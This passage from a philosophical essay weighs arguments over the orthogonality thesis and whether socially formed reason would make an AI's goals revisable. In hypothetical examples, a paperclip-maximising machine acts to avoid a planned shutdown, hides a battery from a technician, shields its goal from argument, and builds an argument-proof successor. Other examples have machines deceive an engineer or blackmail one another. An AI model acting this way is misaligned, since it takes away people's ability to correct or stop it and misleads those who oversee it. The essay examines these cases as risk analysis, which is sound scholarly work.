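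These difficulties are real, but they also affect minds that work together or use methods other than induction. Putnam's argument applies to every computable method of prediction, however it works internally. Suppose Kanzi, Sue and Matata discuss each digit before they announce a joint prediction. If all three are computer programs, together they amount to one larger program, and the same procedure will defeat them. There is no reason to think that human beings can learn every computable pattern either, yet Negarestani treats human beings as his model of general intelligence. So general intelligence cannot require the universality that Putnam showed to be impossible.

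Hume's problem also affects Kanzi. It has to remember which sound Sue used yesterday and expect her to mean the same thing by it today. If a mind could not think without a guarantee that the future would resemble the past, Kanzi could not think. Hume asks whether anyone is justified in making such predictions, and a machine might predict extremely well without answering that question.

The argument does show that no mind can learn from data alone. Sterkenburg notes a similar lesson from machine learning, that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. Goodman himself held that we project "green" and not "grue" because people have long used "green" to make predictions. This gives a community a role in supplying these assumptions, and it might have helped Negarestani. But engineers could also build suitable assumptions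 into a machine, as natural selection presumably built some into us.

In the lecture, Negarestani also doubts that statistics is enough because statistical computation cannot explain causes. A learner may notice that the barometer falls before a storm without knowing whether breaking the barometer would prevent the storm. This is a good objection to a mind that only observes, but a lone machine with arms could break the barometer and find out.

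He also warned there that researchers who turned one successful method, such as machine learning, into a model of the whole mind would eventually stop progress. Progress has continued, though the systems behind it may not be purely inductive in his sense. According to Le, Negarestani proposes that a model of general intelligence should combine several ways of gaining knowledge, as people do. That is sensible advice, but a solitary machine could follow it.

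## The argument from social reason to revisable goals

If Brandom and Negarestani are right, a mind can reason only among others who hold it to norms. Suppose Kanzi grows up with Sue and Matata, learns to make and defend claims, and then says it wants as many paperclips as possible. Negarestani thinks a mind raised this way would have to leave that goal open to criticism.

### The argument in steps

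Taken one step at a time, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A general intelligence can appraise its own ends and revise them.
2. Appraising an end takes concepts, because it means judging whether the end is worth pursuing.
3. Using concepts means answering to norms about what one's judgements imply and exclude.
4. Norms bind only creatures that recognise one another.
5. So a general intelligence belongs, or once belonged, to a community whose members ask one another for reasons.
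6. Members of such a community have to answer for their ends as well as for their beliefs.
7. So a general intelligence answers to reasons about its ends, and cannot be value-indifferent.

Brandom defends the claims about norms and recognition, though the example of the Crusoe with the cube has already cast doubt on the need for recognition. The opening claim comes from Negarestani, who counts weighing values and revising one's aims among the abilities that an artificial general intelligence should share with us. In the conversation he published with Mackay, he ranks intelligence above mind because intelligence also involves asking what ends to use the mind for. He adds that adding more learning algorithms will not produce systematic ways of appraising and revising anything.

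Anyone who accepts this definition hardly needs the rest of the argument. If being intelligent includes, by definition, being able to revise one's ends, then any intelligence has revisable ends, whether or not it interacts with others. The social premises add only that the reasons for revising them may come from someone else.

A more interesting version of the argument starts from a machine that uses concepts for any purpose, such as comparing the prices of steel wire. If concepts require norms and norms require other people, this machine is already among creatures who may ask it for reasons, even if its makers never meant it to examine its goals. The argument then depends on whether the machine has to justify its goals as well as its beliefs.

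Negarestani's best support for this is that concepts are connected to one another. A wish for paperclips would be tied to other judgements, just as Ada's claim about the paint was. Kanzi must have some idea of what a paperclip is, what it does and what making one uses up. If Sue shows that one of these ideas is wrong, correcting it may also change the wish.

Kanzi's wish for paperclips may also go unrevised, because a thinker whose commitments conflict often has some choice about which to give up. Kanzi could keep the wish and adjust other commitments to fit it.

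### What Negarestani claims and what Le adds

Negarestani writes that if machines use concepts, can reason about what to do and are autonomous, their ideals, whatever these are, will necessarily be "susceptible to the self-correcting propensities of reason" (p. 397 of the book, quoted by Le). Negarestani also writes on that page, in a sentence Moynihan quotes, that an artificial agent with the full range of human conceptual abilities can have "neither indelible norms nor fixed goals", even if its makers originally wired it to maximise paperclips.

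Negarestani argued in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, an earlier essay for e-flux, that reason's autonomy includes the freedom to assess and reconstruct itself. The claim about goals applies this idea to machines, but only to those that meet the conditions. "Susceptible" means that such a machine's goals could be revised, even if they never are.

Le, who himself prefers Land, draws a stronger conclusion in his summary of Negarestani. He writes that there is "no need to fear a malevolent AGI", because a machine with the social conditions of mind could revise its goals in dialogue with humans or other machines. But many people have been dangerous even though they could have revised their goals in dialogue.

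Negarestani's writing does not support this interpretation. In the second part of his essay *What Is Philosophy?*, also for e-flux, he describes an intelligence that recognises the good and brings it about, but he denies that this makes it either benevolent or malevolent. He argues that it must emancipate itself from its makers and that they ought to speed this up. It will acknowledge them as part of its history without letting them obstruct it. He may be right about what we would owe such a being, but his account offers little reassurance.

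In the same essay, Negarestani distinguishes two kinds of ends. Avoiding a piece of rotten food is an end that lapses once achieved, whereas health keeps giving reasons to act. He calls ends like health inexhaustible, and his ideal intelligence acts from them. Making as many paperclips as possible can never be completed either, so this distinction does not exclude it. On his account, it is excluded because the ideal intelligence keeps asking what it is and what sort of life would be good for it, and treats its answers as revisable.

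He also says that the ultimate ends of such an intelligence are to maintain and develop its own autonomy. This is in tension with the claim that it can have no fixed goals. He could reply that autonomy makes revision possible, and so is not itself among the goals to be revised. Even so, a machine devoted to its own autonomy might have strong reasons to resist anyone who tried to correct it.

### Being right and producing more

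Moynihan defends the claim about goals by arguing that people who fear maximisers confuse being correct with producing more. He reuses the point about rules that he made against Roden. The correct spelling of "rhythm" does not become less correct if half a class misspells it, or more correct if the other half writes it out a thousand times. To think at all is to measure one's judgements against standards like this. Moynihan concludes that an intelligence cannot become more powerful without also being able to become more right. He therefore thinks that worries about superintelligences with enormous abilities and stunted values are probably overwrought.

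Moynihan traces the confusion to the principle of plenitude, an old metaphysical doctrine that no legitimate possibility remains unrealised. Leibniz and others used it to argue that the world is as just as it could be. Moynihan thinks that many modern writers have reversed the principle and treat whatever manages to exist and spread as justified by that fact. He borrows the phrase "brute-forcing intelligence" from the philosopher Peter Wolfendale, whom Urbanomic's *Artificial Will* places with Negarestani in a "neo-rationalist" school. He applies it to the hope that enough computation or data will produce a general intelligence without any standards for judging what is worth thinking.

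This is a fair criticism of anyone who believes that success makes a thought correct, but Bostrom's machine need not believe that. It can want more paperclips and still see that a widespread belief may be false or a huge plan stupid. Its goal doesn't determine which of its judgements are correct. If it miscounts its stock, it has made a mistake by the ordinary standards of arithmetic. Utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible are in the same position, and their goal isn't taken to show that they can't think.

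Moynihan also argues that to judge objectively is to measure something against the good, and that the good implies the better. On this view, a mind that cares about being right about steel wire will be drawn to ask whether paperclips are worth making. But "better" means more accurate when applied to a judgement about the wire, and more worthwhile when applied to a use for it. Moynihan needs to explain why a mind that cares about accuracy must also care about worth, and the difference between being right and producing more does not explain this.

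### Three conclusions of different strength

If the argument succeeds, it might establish any of the following:

- The machine's goals are open to challenge. There can be a good objection to them, and the machine is at fault if it ignores one.
- Its goals would in fact change in response to good objections.
- They would change towards regard for human beings.

A creature's goals are open to challenge as long as the creature can be right or wrong to have them. This is true of a lifelong fanatic who could have seen on any day that his cause was worthless but never did. It can even be true of the medical machine that treats a patient's objection as a threat to its programming, if the machine can be wrong to do so.

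For the machine's goals to change, someone must also have a good objection that appeals to something the machine already accepts or could come to accept. The machine must hear the objection and understand it as one. The conclusion must then motivate the machine to change its goals. A smoker may agree with every argument against smoking and still light another cigarette. Brandom's theory is of little help with this last step, because it describes what speakers are committed to doing, and he accepts that they often fail to do it.

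It is even harder to show that a machine would care about human beings, since it might reason its way out of wanting paperclips and into a goal no better for us. Le reports an example from Land, who agrees with Negarestani that a superintelligence would not stay bound by the goals we gave it, and considers it hubris to suppose that we can choose our ends while it cannot. But Land expects it to notice that every goal requires intelligence, decide that intelligence was what its makers really wanted, and put all its resources into improving itself. Urbanomic's *Artificial Will* presents a similar view, based on Nietzsche's idea of the will to power, that the true end of any intelligent system is to acquire means.

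An agent's need for intelligence to achieve its goals is a poor reason to conclude that it wants intelligence for its own sake. A person who needs money for everything she wants does not therefore want money for its own sake, and a paperclip-maker would stop improving its mind once further improvements meant fewer paperclips overall. Still, Land has described a machine that revises its goals without coming to care any more about people. To exclude it, someone would have to show that the best reasons favour human beings and that the machine would find them, or that the machine would treat human objections as having some authority.

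Only this last conclusion would rule out a machine that is value-indifferent in the sense of not caring about human values. None of the conclusions rules out a machine whose goal was arbitrary to begin with, as Negarestani concedes when he mentions the original wiring.

### A paperclip-maker gives its reasons

The article *Orthogonality Thesis*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical alien who credibly offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make many. The article concludes from this that an intelligent agent could pursue paperclips, or nearly anything else, with no difficulty beyond working out how to get them.

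That is convincing as far as the means go. People making paperclips for the alien's money and a machine whose goal was paperclips for their own sake would ask the same questions about ore, wire and factories, but they would give different reasons for making the paperclips.

Suppose Ada visits the machine, which speaks fluently and keeps track of its commitments. She asks why it has bought the steel from an old bridge, and it replies that bridge steel makes good wire, which it wants for paperclips. She then asks why it wants so many paperclips. The people in the alien story could have answered that question by mentioning the money, and she could then have asked what they meant to buy, but the machine has to give a different answer.

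In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom discusses three patterns of practical reasoning, which is reasoning that ends in a decision, using the examples of an umbrella, a bank employee's necktie and a piece of harmful gossip. The machine could model its answer on any of these patterns.

| Brandom's example | Who can reason this way | What the machine might say |
|---|---|---|
| Only my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open it | Anyone who prefers to stay dry | Only this steel will get me more paperclips, so I shall buy it |
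| I am a bank employee going to work, so I shall wear a necktie | Anyone with that job, whatever they prefer | I run a paperclip factory, so I shall make paperclips |
| Repeating the gossip would harm someone to no purpose, so I shall keep quiet | Anyone at all | Leaving this steel unbent would be a waste, so I shall bend it |

Brandom, following Sellars, thinks the reasoning in each example is good as it stands, just as "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" is. Many philosophers would say instead that each example leaves out a premise about what the person wants, and that the full version of the first would begin "I want to stay dry". For Brandom, words like "want" and "ought" let people say openly which inferences they endorse. When Ada says she wants to stay dry, she tells Ben to expect her to reason the same way about raincoats and awnings. He can accept that this is good reasoning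 for her without accepting it for himself, since he may enjoy the rain.

Brandom refuses to reduce any of the patterns to another. Followers of Hume tend to treat every reason for action like the one about the umbrella, while followers of Kant tend to look for reasons like the one against gossip. Keeping the patterns separate matters for the machine because some of its answers are more open to criticism than others.

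If the machine appeals to its job, Ada can ask who gave it the job and on what terms. Perhaps the customer ordered ten thousand paperclips and has since gone out of business. Other people administer the terms of a role, and they can tell the machine that its work is done.

If the machine says that anyone ought to bend the steel, its claim applies to Ada too. She can ask why a standing bridge is wasteful, and the machine owes her a reason beyond its own tastes. This is the most ambitious answer and the easiest to attack.

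The machine is safest saying that it prefers paperclips. Ada can still show that bridge steel is brittle, or that this preference conflicts with another of the machine's preferences. But Brandom sets no limit on what a creature may prefer, and a preference for paperclips supports inferences just as a preference for staying dry does.

### Whether a flawless scorekeeper could still want paperclips

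It seems that the machine could keep its preference while accepting every consequence of its beliefs, withdrawing any claim it could not defend and accurately tracking what Ada is committed to. Knowing that bank employees are supposed to wear neckties would not require it to give up the preference either.

Brandom himself notes a difference between belief and action that supports this answer. Ben can take over Ada's claim that the paint is green and refer any doubts to her. He cannot take over her preference for green paint in the same way, because her entitlement to it does not entitle him. So, for Brandom, taking part in giving and asking for reasons does not by itself bring a commitment that plays the role for desire that truth plays for belief. If two speakers disagree about whether a coin is copper, one of them is wrong, but if one wants paperclips and the other wants the bridge, the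 practice alone does not imply that either has made a mistake.

A defender of Negarestani can point to the reasoning about gossip, which is supposed to be good for anyone. Ada accepts that reasoning, so by her score the machine is committed to leaving the bridge alone if people would die without it, though the machine's own score includes no such commitment. Since there is no official score, anyone who calls the machine's score flawless has already sided with the machine against Ada. Ada can properly say that the machine has reasoned badly, but she can't show it a contradiction among the things it accepts, as Ben could when Ada called the same paint red and green.

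Even if the machine cannot understand the word "harm" without accepting that harm is a reason to stop, it could still track what Ada calls harm and predict what she will do about it, as an atheist can track what a believer considers sacred. Understanding the word might require that acceptance if a word's meaning depends on the inferences people draw from it, because someone who never drew any practical conclusion from "harm" might have missed its point. The machine could then decline to use the word for its own purposes. Brandom likes to recall that Oscar Wilde, when a lawyer asked him in court whether a story was blasphemous, replied that "blasphemous" was not a word of his.

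The machine would find it harder to avoid all unconditional reasons. A scorekeeper ought to defend its claims when someone properly challenges them and withdraw those it cannot defend, whether or not this produces paperclips. So the machine already understands what it is to have a reason that does not depend on its preferences. Ada can begin there, but she would still have to explain why a creature that accepts such reasons about its assertions should accept them about bridges.

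The social account also gives Ada some authority over what the goal means. If the machine alone decided what counted as a paperclip, it could call any lump of steel a paperclip and stop work. If it means anything definite by "paperclip", Ada may correct how it uses the word. She might persuade it that a loop of wire too small to hold two sheets together is not a paperclip, and it would then have to redesign its factories. This would change its conduct a good deal, but its goal would still be to make paperclips.

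### Guarding a goal and holding it for reasons

The machine also has Bostrom's reason to protect its goal. Suppose it expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal and none if it gives the goal up, and it sees a one per cent chance that listening to Ada will make it give the goal up. Listening then reduces its expected output by ten million paperclips. It will hear her out only if it expects to learn something that would increase its output by more than that, such as the location of a large deposit of iron ore.

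This calculation includes the chance that Ada will persuade the creature, but not whether she would be right. Bribery, hypnosis and a sound argument would all count as the same loss. A follower of Brandom can reply that a creature that treats arguments this way has its goal much as a thermostat has a setting. It does not hold the goal for reasons, because that would require being willing to give the goal up if the reasons turned out to be bad.

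People also protect what they value, and often they should. A doctor would refuse a drug that made her indifferent to her patients, and nobody would call her closed-minded. She refuses because the drug would change her mind without giving her any reason to change it. But if a colleague argued that she was caring for her patients in the wrong way, she ought to listen. Similarly, the machine could refuse to let Ada reprogram it without being a worse reasoner, but not refuse to listen to her because she might convince it.

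Bostrom's defenders could answer that reasons have to stop somewhere. Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, because sickness is painful. If we ask why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Hume thought such questions always end in something a person wants for its own sake. If the machine is like a thermostat because it cannot say why it wants paperclips, then the man is like a thermostat too, because he cannot say why he hates pain.

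In Brandom's account, however, speakers are often entitled to a commitment by default and need not justify it until someone has a good reason to challenge it. The man can hate pain without a reason and still listen to a physiotherapist who says that a painful exercise will mend his knee. Likewise, the machine may be entitled to want paperclips without a reason. It goes wrong when it ensures that no reason could ever count against wanting them.

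Even then, the machine may go wrong only about paperclips. A chemist who never lets anyone question one of her political convictions can still be an excellent chemist and a member of the community of reasoners. Negarestani would have to show that keeping one goal from being questioned damages the rest of a mind, or that a mind cannot do this for long. The connections between concepts give this some support, since the machine would keep meeting facts that bear on whether paperclips are worth having. But a capable machine might be better than the chemist at not letting such facts call its goal into question.

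### Why a machine should care about being an agent

Even if Negarestani could show all this, and that anything that does not respond to reasons about its goals is not really an agent, such a machine might still be possible, because it might not need to be an agent to pursue its goals.

The philosopher David Enoch raised this objection in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) against related theories, including those of Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman, who hoped to derive norms for action from what it is to act. For Korsgaard, to act is to make oneself into a unified agent, which requires following certain principles. For Velleman, an agent aims to make sense of what it does. If agency involves such an aim, every agent is subject to the norms that come with it, whatever else it wants.

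Enoch imagines someone who accepts all this and asks why she should be an agent. She would be happy to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the built-in aim. Checkmate is the aim of chess, but that gives a person no reason to pursue it unless she has some reason to play. Similarly, if real intelligence revises its goals, that gives the paperclip-maker no reason to revise its own unless it has some reason to be really intelligent.

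Velleman and Luca Ferrero replied that agency differs from chess because nobody can step outside agency to ask why they should be an agent. A person can give up chess and still think about whether to take it up again. But anyone who asks why they should be an agent is asking for a reason and is ready to act on the answer, which already makes them an agent. Velleman added that the question makes no sense from outside agency, where nothing counts as a reason.

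Enoch answered in "Shmagency Revisited" (2011) that being unable to leave a game gives a player no reason to care about winning it. He also denied that the objection needs a shmagent to voice it, because a theory that doesn't explain why the norms of agency matter fails whether or not anyone could sincerely object from outside agency.

The replies are more persuasive against a philosopher than against a machine. Negarestani can fairly tell a philosopher who demands reasons that she has joined the practice she claims to doubt, but the paperclip-maker need not demand reasons at all. If it is a shmagent, it can keep buying steel without ever asking whether it should be something else. The important question for everyone else is how much it could do while remaining a shmagent.

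A machine that really is an agent might also find a way to protect its goal from revision. Ferrero allows that people can end their own agency, as in suicide, though deciding to do so is itself a last exercise of agency. A human being who does this usually gives up every other aim as well. But if the paperclip-maker expected Ada's arguments to win in the end, it could build a second machine that made paperclips and ignored all arguments, and then switch itself off. That would be a sensible precaution given the goal it still had.

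## Whether a powerful planner needs social reason

The main reply to Negarestani from people who worry about AI risk is that a paperclip-maker that never asks whether its goal is worth having could still buy up all the world's steel, even though it may not count as an agent. They can accept his use of the words "reason" and "agent" and still worry about a machine that has no reason and isn't an agent. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for this reply because he stated it as a claim about intelligence, not rationality.

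### Planning well and caring about the wrong things

Some philosophers call a person rational only if she plans well and also cares about what there is reason to care about. Bostrom leaves the second requirement out of "intelligence". He explains why with an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he never cares about pain that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, and he has no belief about Tuesdays that would explain this.

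Suppose a dentist offers Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, a filling on Monday with an anaesthetic or on Tuesday without one. He books Tuesday because the injection on Monday would sting a little. Parfit adds that once Tuesday comes, the man minds what is happening to him as much as anyone would, so he will want to run out of the surgery. A good planner would foresee this and pay a friend on Sunday to hold him in the chair, so planning better would make his Tuesday worse.

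Parfit thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense. He treats morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would act on them, a machine might plan perfectly while lacking whatever faculty that understanding requires. Bostrom wants to know what different systems would do, and a system that isn't rational by a philosopher's standard could still have enormous influence on the world.

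This reply works against the claim that a superintelligence would be too rational to want paperclips, but it works less well against the social account. Parfit's man differs from other people in only one preference. He talks, keeps appointments and bargains, and he presumably learned all this from others. His case shows that someone can plan well with a gap in his rationality, but not that anything could plan well with no rationality at all. To show that, Bostrom needs a powerful planner that does not take part in giving and asking for reasons.

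### Armstrong's argument from what could exist

Stuart Armstrong, who was Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, tries to show in *General Purpose Intelligence* that such planners are possible. He calls an agent intelligent if it achieves its goals in many kinds of situation, whatever goes on inside it, though he thinks "efficiency" would be a better word. An agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points, so a machine that ends up making ice cream wherever it is put has making ice cream as a goal. A system could meet both definitions without having any concepts.

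Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false. An agent that wants above all to be inefficient will not stay efficient for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI combines Solomonoff's method of prediction with a rule for choosing the actions with the highest expected reward. Anyone who can measure a goal can turn it into a reward signal, so AIXI would pursue paperclips as well as any other goal. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong adds a second stage. He imagines giving an AIXI-like super-agent the job of designing a machine that could exist in our universe and would make as many paperclips as possible.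 If the super-agent can do this, then the machine it designs is possible, even though the super-agent itself is not.

Someone who denies the thesis must therefore name a goal for which the super-agent would fail. They must also hold that a human society would fail even with a million years to work on the problem, and that neither training nor evolutionary pressure could ever produce an efficient machine with that goal. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

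A follower of Brandom might challenge the argument's assumption that the super-agent would succeed. Perhaps the best possible paperclip-maker is a community of reasoners, who might one day persuade each other to stop making paperclips. But the super-agent would foresee that and could choose a slightly less able machine that would keep making them. To block the argument here, the follower would have to claim that every highly effective machine must be open to reasons about its goal, even one that a designer of unlimited skill had built to be closed to them. Brandom's arguments are about what it takes to mean something, and it is hard to see how they could support such a broad claim about what a machine can bring about.

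The social account is more relevant to a problem that Armstrong mentions in a footnote and sets aside. AIXI maximises a signal, and unless something connects that signal with paperclips, the machine's goal is just whatever sets off its detector. Brandom may be right that a machine could not settle alone what counts as a paperclip, but a machine that covered the Earth with things that set off a faulty paperclip detector would be no safer than one that covered it with paperclips.

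Armstrong does not claim to have proved that people could build such machines. He argues only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on the goals of the machines people could build. Part of his case is that one classic design has orthogonality built into it. The programmers write a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and the rest of the program searches for the actions with the highest expected score. They can replace the function without changing the search.

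### What plotting requires

In the passage Le quotes, Negarestani answers that self-knowledge is necessary for governing oneself, appraising values, organising goals, improving oneself, persuading and plotting, and that Kanzi gained it only by learning to talk with Sue and Matata. If this is right, a machine that can plot must also be social, so it cannot consistently be described as closed to reasons.

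"Self-knowledge" covers more than one thing, however. A warehouse robot tracks its own position and battery much as it tracks the shelves, as information about one more object in the building. Kanzi learned to think of itself as having a point of view that might be mistaken, and as having to answer for what it said. Only this second kind of self-knowledge seems to require other minds, if either does.

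Suppose the paperclip-maker predicts that a technician will switch it off on Friday. Its model of the world includes its own power supply, and it predicts more paperclips from plans that keep the power on, so it chooses one of those. The robot's kind of self-knowledge is enough for this. Most of the other abilities on Negarestani's list also have a thin version and a richer one.

| Ability | What prediction and search could do | What seems to need concepts |
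|---|---|---|
| Organising goals | Split a plan into steps and drop any step that lowers the score | Explain why the plan is worth following |
| Self-improvement | Test altered copies and keep those that score higher | Ask what would make a mind better |
| Threats | Predict that people will comply after hearing certain words | Claim a right to punish |
| Persuasion | Predict which words will change what a listener does | Offer a reason that one takes to be good |
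| Bargaining | Predict how the other side will respond to each offer | Make a promise and accept blame for breaking it |
| Plotting | Choose actions that observers will not notice in time | Understand that one is deceiving somebody |
| Appraising values | Nothing comparable, because the score is fixed | Judge whether an end is worth having |

The machine that people fear could work with only the capacities in the middle column. It does not appraise its values, which is part of what makes it frightening. Negarestani is right that storytellers often attribute the capacities in the last column to such machines without justification, but they could usually describe the machines in more modest terms without changing how the story ends.

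Persuasion is a harder case than the table suggests. A machine might sell a lot of soap by recording which phrases work. But to convince an engineer that a dangerous factory is safe, it must produce an argument whose faults she will not find. To do this, it has to keep track of what she already accepts and what she thinks follows from it, much as Ben keeps score of Ada's claims. It can do that without making claims of its own, just as a historian can work out what a horoscope commits an astrologer to without believing in astrology. Brandom would add that the machine's sentences mean something only because people like the engineer use them. The machine would then depend on a human community for the meaning of its words, but it might do just as much damage.

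Calculation can replace trust in bargaining. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines a machine that wants to preserve ecosystems and kidnaps a less powerful paperclip maximiser. The captor can read the maximiser's source code, and it orders the maximiser to adopt the captor's goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise.

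The captor can check the maximiser's code, so it does not need the maximiser's word. The maximiser cannot check the captor, so it has to estimate the probability *p* that the offer is honest. Obeying is worth *p* × 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips and refusing is worth roughly none, so it obeys unless *p* is practically zero. Neither machine treats a promise as binding. Häggström notes that the example may fail under functional decision theory, a controversial account of rational choice on which it might be rational to resist such blackmail. Even then, the maximiser would refuse because of a calculation, not because the captor had wronged it.

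Plotting seems to require the idea that other people can be wrong, which Davidson thought nobody could have without language. A planner does need something that serves the same function. To hide a spare battery from a technician behind a panel, it has to keep separate records of what the technician can see and what is there. A poker program bluffs because betting on some weak hands raises its expected winnings, and it can win money from its opponents this way even if it has no concept of a false belief.

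Negarestani has a better case if he appeals to an ability that the table omits, which is noticing when one's own categories are misleading and inventing new ones. A machine that went far beyond human science would need this ability. AIXI avoids the need by considering every computable hypothesis at once. A real planner can consider only a few, so it would have to judge which were worth considering, and it might well need something that deserves to be called concepts. But the Crusoe with the cube corrected his own diagrams alone. Negarestani may be entitled to conclude that a powerful planner has concepts, but he would still have to show that it reasons with others.

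### Müller and Cannon on two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a different complaint about what storytellers assume. They set out the standard argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

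Both premises seem true to them only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which is the whole range of human mental abilities at a higher level, while the premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence. An argument that switches between these senses doesn't prove its conclusion. General intelligence does include the instrumental kind, but orthogonality would then hold for only one part of the machine's mind, and another part could still question the goal.

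They then ask whether either sense of intelligence could be used in both premises. If the machine has general intelligence, it should be able to do what people do, and people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones. If it has only instrumental intelligence, they question how it would ever consider anything beyond its task. A chess program searches for good moves on 64 squares and doesn't represent the electricity it uses. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account that it can't win if someone unplugs it, and that fact lies outside its original "frame", the set of things it treats as relevant.

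Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep asking what the problem is, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Once a machine can widen its frame like this, they see no reason why it should stop before it considers its own goal. They imagine a massively improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They find it arbitrary that in the usual stories it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

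Their general is an awkward example, though, because she widens her frame without questioning her goal. She gives up the battle to win the war. There is also a reason to draw the line where the stories do. A machine that wants only to win can use the thought that it might be turned off, because that risk affects which actions lead to victory, but the thought that other things matter more does not help it win.

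Their better example is an adult who plays chess with a young child, decides that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and lets the child win. Here the adult does give up the goal of winning. A defender of the orthogonality thesis will say that winning was never the adult's final goal. That may be true, but if the defender says the same whenever someone gives up a goal for a better one, no case could count against the thesis.

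### Häggström's reply

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, answers that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of a mental ability that wouldn't serve some goal, and until somebody finds one, he treats all intelligence as instrumental. A superintelligent machine could think about its final goal, but it would judge any rival goal by the one it already had, as Bostrom's paperclip-maker judged the proposal about staples.

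He answers the complaint about an arbitrary line by distinguishing between being able to consider a thought and being able to come to believe it. A superintelligence can consider any thought that we can, but greater intelligence makes some thoughts harder to believe, such as the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. If a machine cares only about Go, and "better" means "wins more games" to it, then it is false for that machine that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, and the machine's intelligence leads it to reject the thought.

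Brandom would object to the step about meaning. Speakers do not decide alone what their words mean, so a Go machine that used "better" to mean "wins more games" would have changed the subject rather than refuted us. Häggström has another answer that does not depend on what the word means. The machine could use our definition, whatever it was, agree that killing everyone would be bad by it, and ask why it should care. He imagines it working out that the killings would break the Ten Commandments and carrying on with its plan.

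The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips. Häggström replied that if the machine changed its goal for that reason, making paperclips had never really been its final goal. He now admits that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals, which is the point in dispute.

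He thinks Müller and Cannon are right only if three disputed claims all hold: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts that it holds but cannot rule it out, so he concludes that this possibility reduces the danger without removing it.

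Even the Tall Order might not save us. Bostrom considered the possibility that the true morality demands as much pleasure as possible. A machine that obeyed it would have a reason to replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Müller and Cannon see some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they say that if it were, we should probably not call it a risk.

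The charge of ambiguity helps Negarestani less than he might hope. He also denies that problem-solving is intelligence, and he too would ask why a mind that can reflect on everything else should stop at its own goals. But Müller and Cannon rely on the fact that humans reflect on their goals, and they say nothing about recognition. If general intelligence entails reflection, a machine that had never met anyone would reflect as well as Kanzi does. They also grant that an instrumental superintelligence is possible, which Negarestani needed to rule out, and they warn that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

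Häggström also borrows a picture from Armstrong that helps to compare the positions. In it, a machine's changing goal is a path through the space of all possible goals, and the positions differ on where the path could stop. It could stop almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only at what morality demands if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. There might also be only a few stopping places, in which case engineers would have to start the machine on a path towards a good one. Negarestani's view that a mind of the right kind has no fixed goals would fit a path that never stops. Nick Land thinks every path leads to the same place, which isn't morality.

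### Bitcoin as a rival to discussion

Land also expects a superintelligence to outgrow its makers' goals, but he denies that it would have to be social. Le sets out and accepts Land's argument from *Crypto-Current*, a book about Bitcoin that Land began publishing in draft on his blog in 2018.

Digital money is easy to copy, so a dishonest person could try to spend the same coin twice. Banks prevent this by keeping the accounts, and their customers have to trust them. Bitcoin uses a public ledger, the blockchain, which many computers store. Some of these computers, called miners, compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner adds the next batch of payments to the ledger and receives new coins. The computers reject any payment with a coin that its owner has already spent, without anyone having to discuss it.

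Brandom compared a conversation to a game in which the players are also the referees. Land is interested in Bitcoin as a game that, in his words, "produces binding decisions without a referee". On Le's reading, Bitcoin separates real payments from false ones more reliably than people could by exchanging reasons, since people are biased and make mistakes. Social reason would then be one selective process among others, such as markets, and not the best. Markets ruin an inefficient firm whether or not anyone has argued that it deserves to fail. Le adds that a machine could improve itself without conversation, and points to connectionism, which explains intelligent behaviour by the links among many simple units.

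Bitcoin settles only a narrow question, however. If a thief gets hold of Ada's password and sends himself her coins, the ledger records a valid payment, but he has still stolen them. The protocol cannot settle disputes about the protocol either. In 2017 Bitcoin's users argued about how much data each batch of payments should hold, failed to agree, and split into two currencies. And a bitcoin is money only because people treat it as money, so it looks like one of Brandom's normative statuses. Bitcoin is better evidence that people can agree on a rule and leave a machine to apply it than that a machine can replace their reasoning.

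Land is right, regardless of his claims about Bitcoin, that a process can produce very effective things without anyone judging them, as natural selection produced eyes. If such a process produced a machine that could outdo us, Negarestani might be right to deny that it was intelligent, but we would be no better off than if it were.

### Whether intelligence becomes the goal

Land also has his own argument against orthogonality, which starts from the premise that every goal requires intelligence. Bostrom would agree and call intelligence a useful means. Land instead concludes that intelligence is the real end and particular goals are means to it, because those goals come and go while the need for intelligence remains. Le adds that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Negarestani all mistakenly think a mind's norms can be independent of the processes that serve them.

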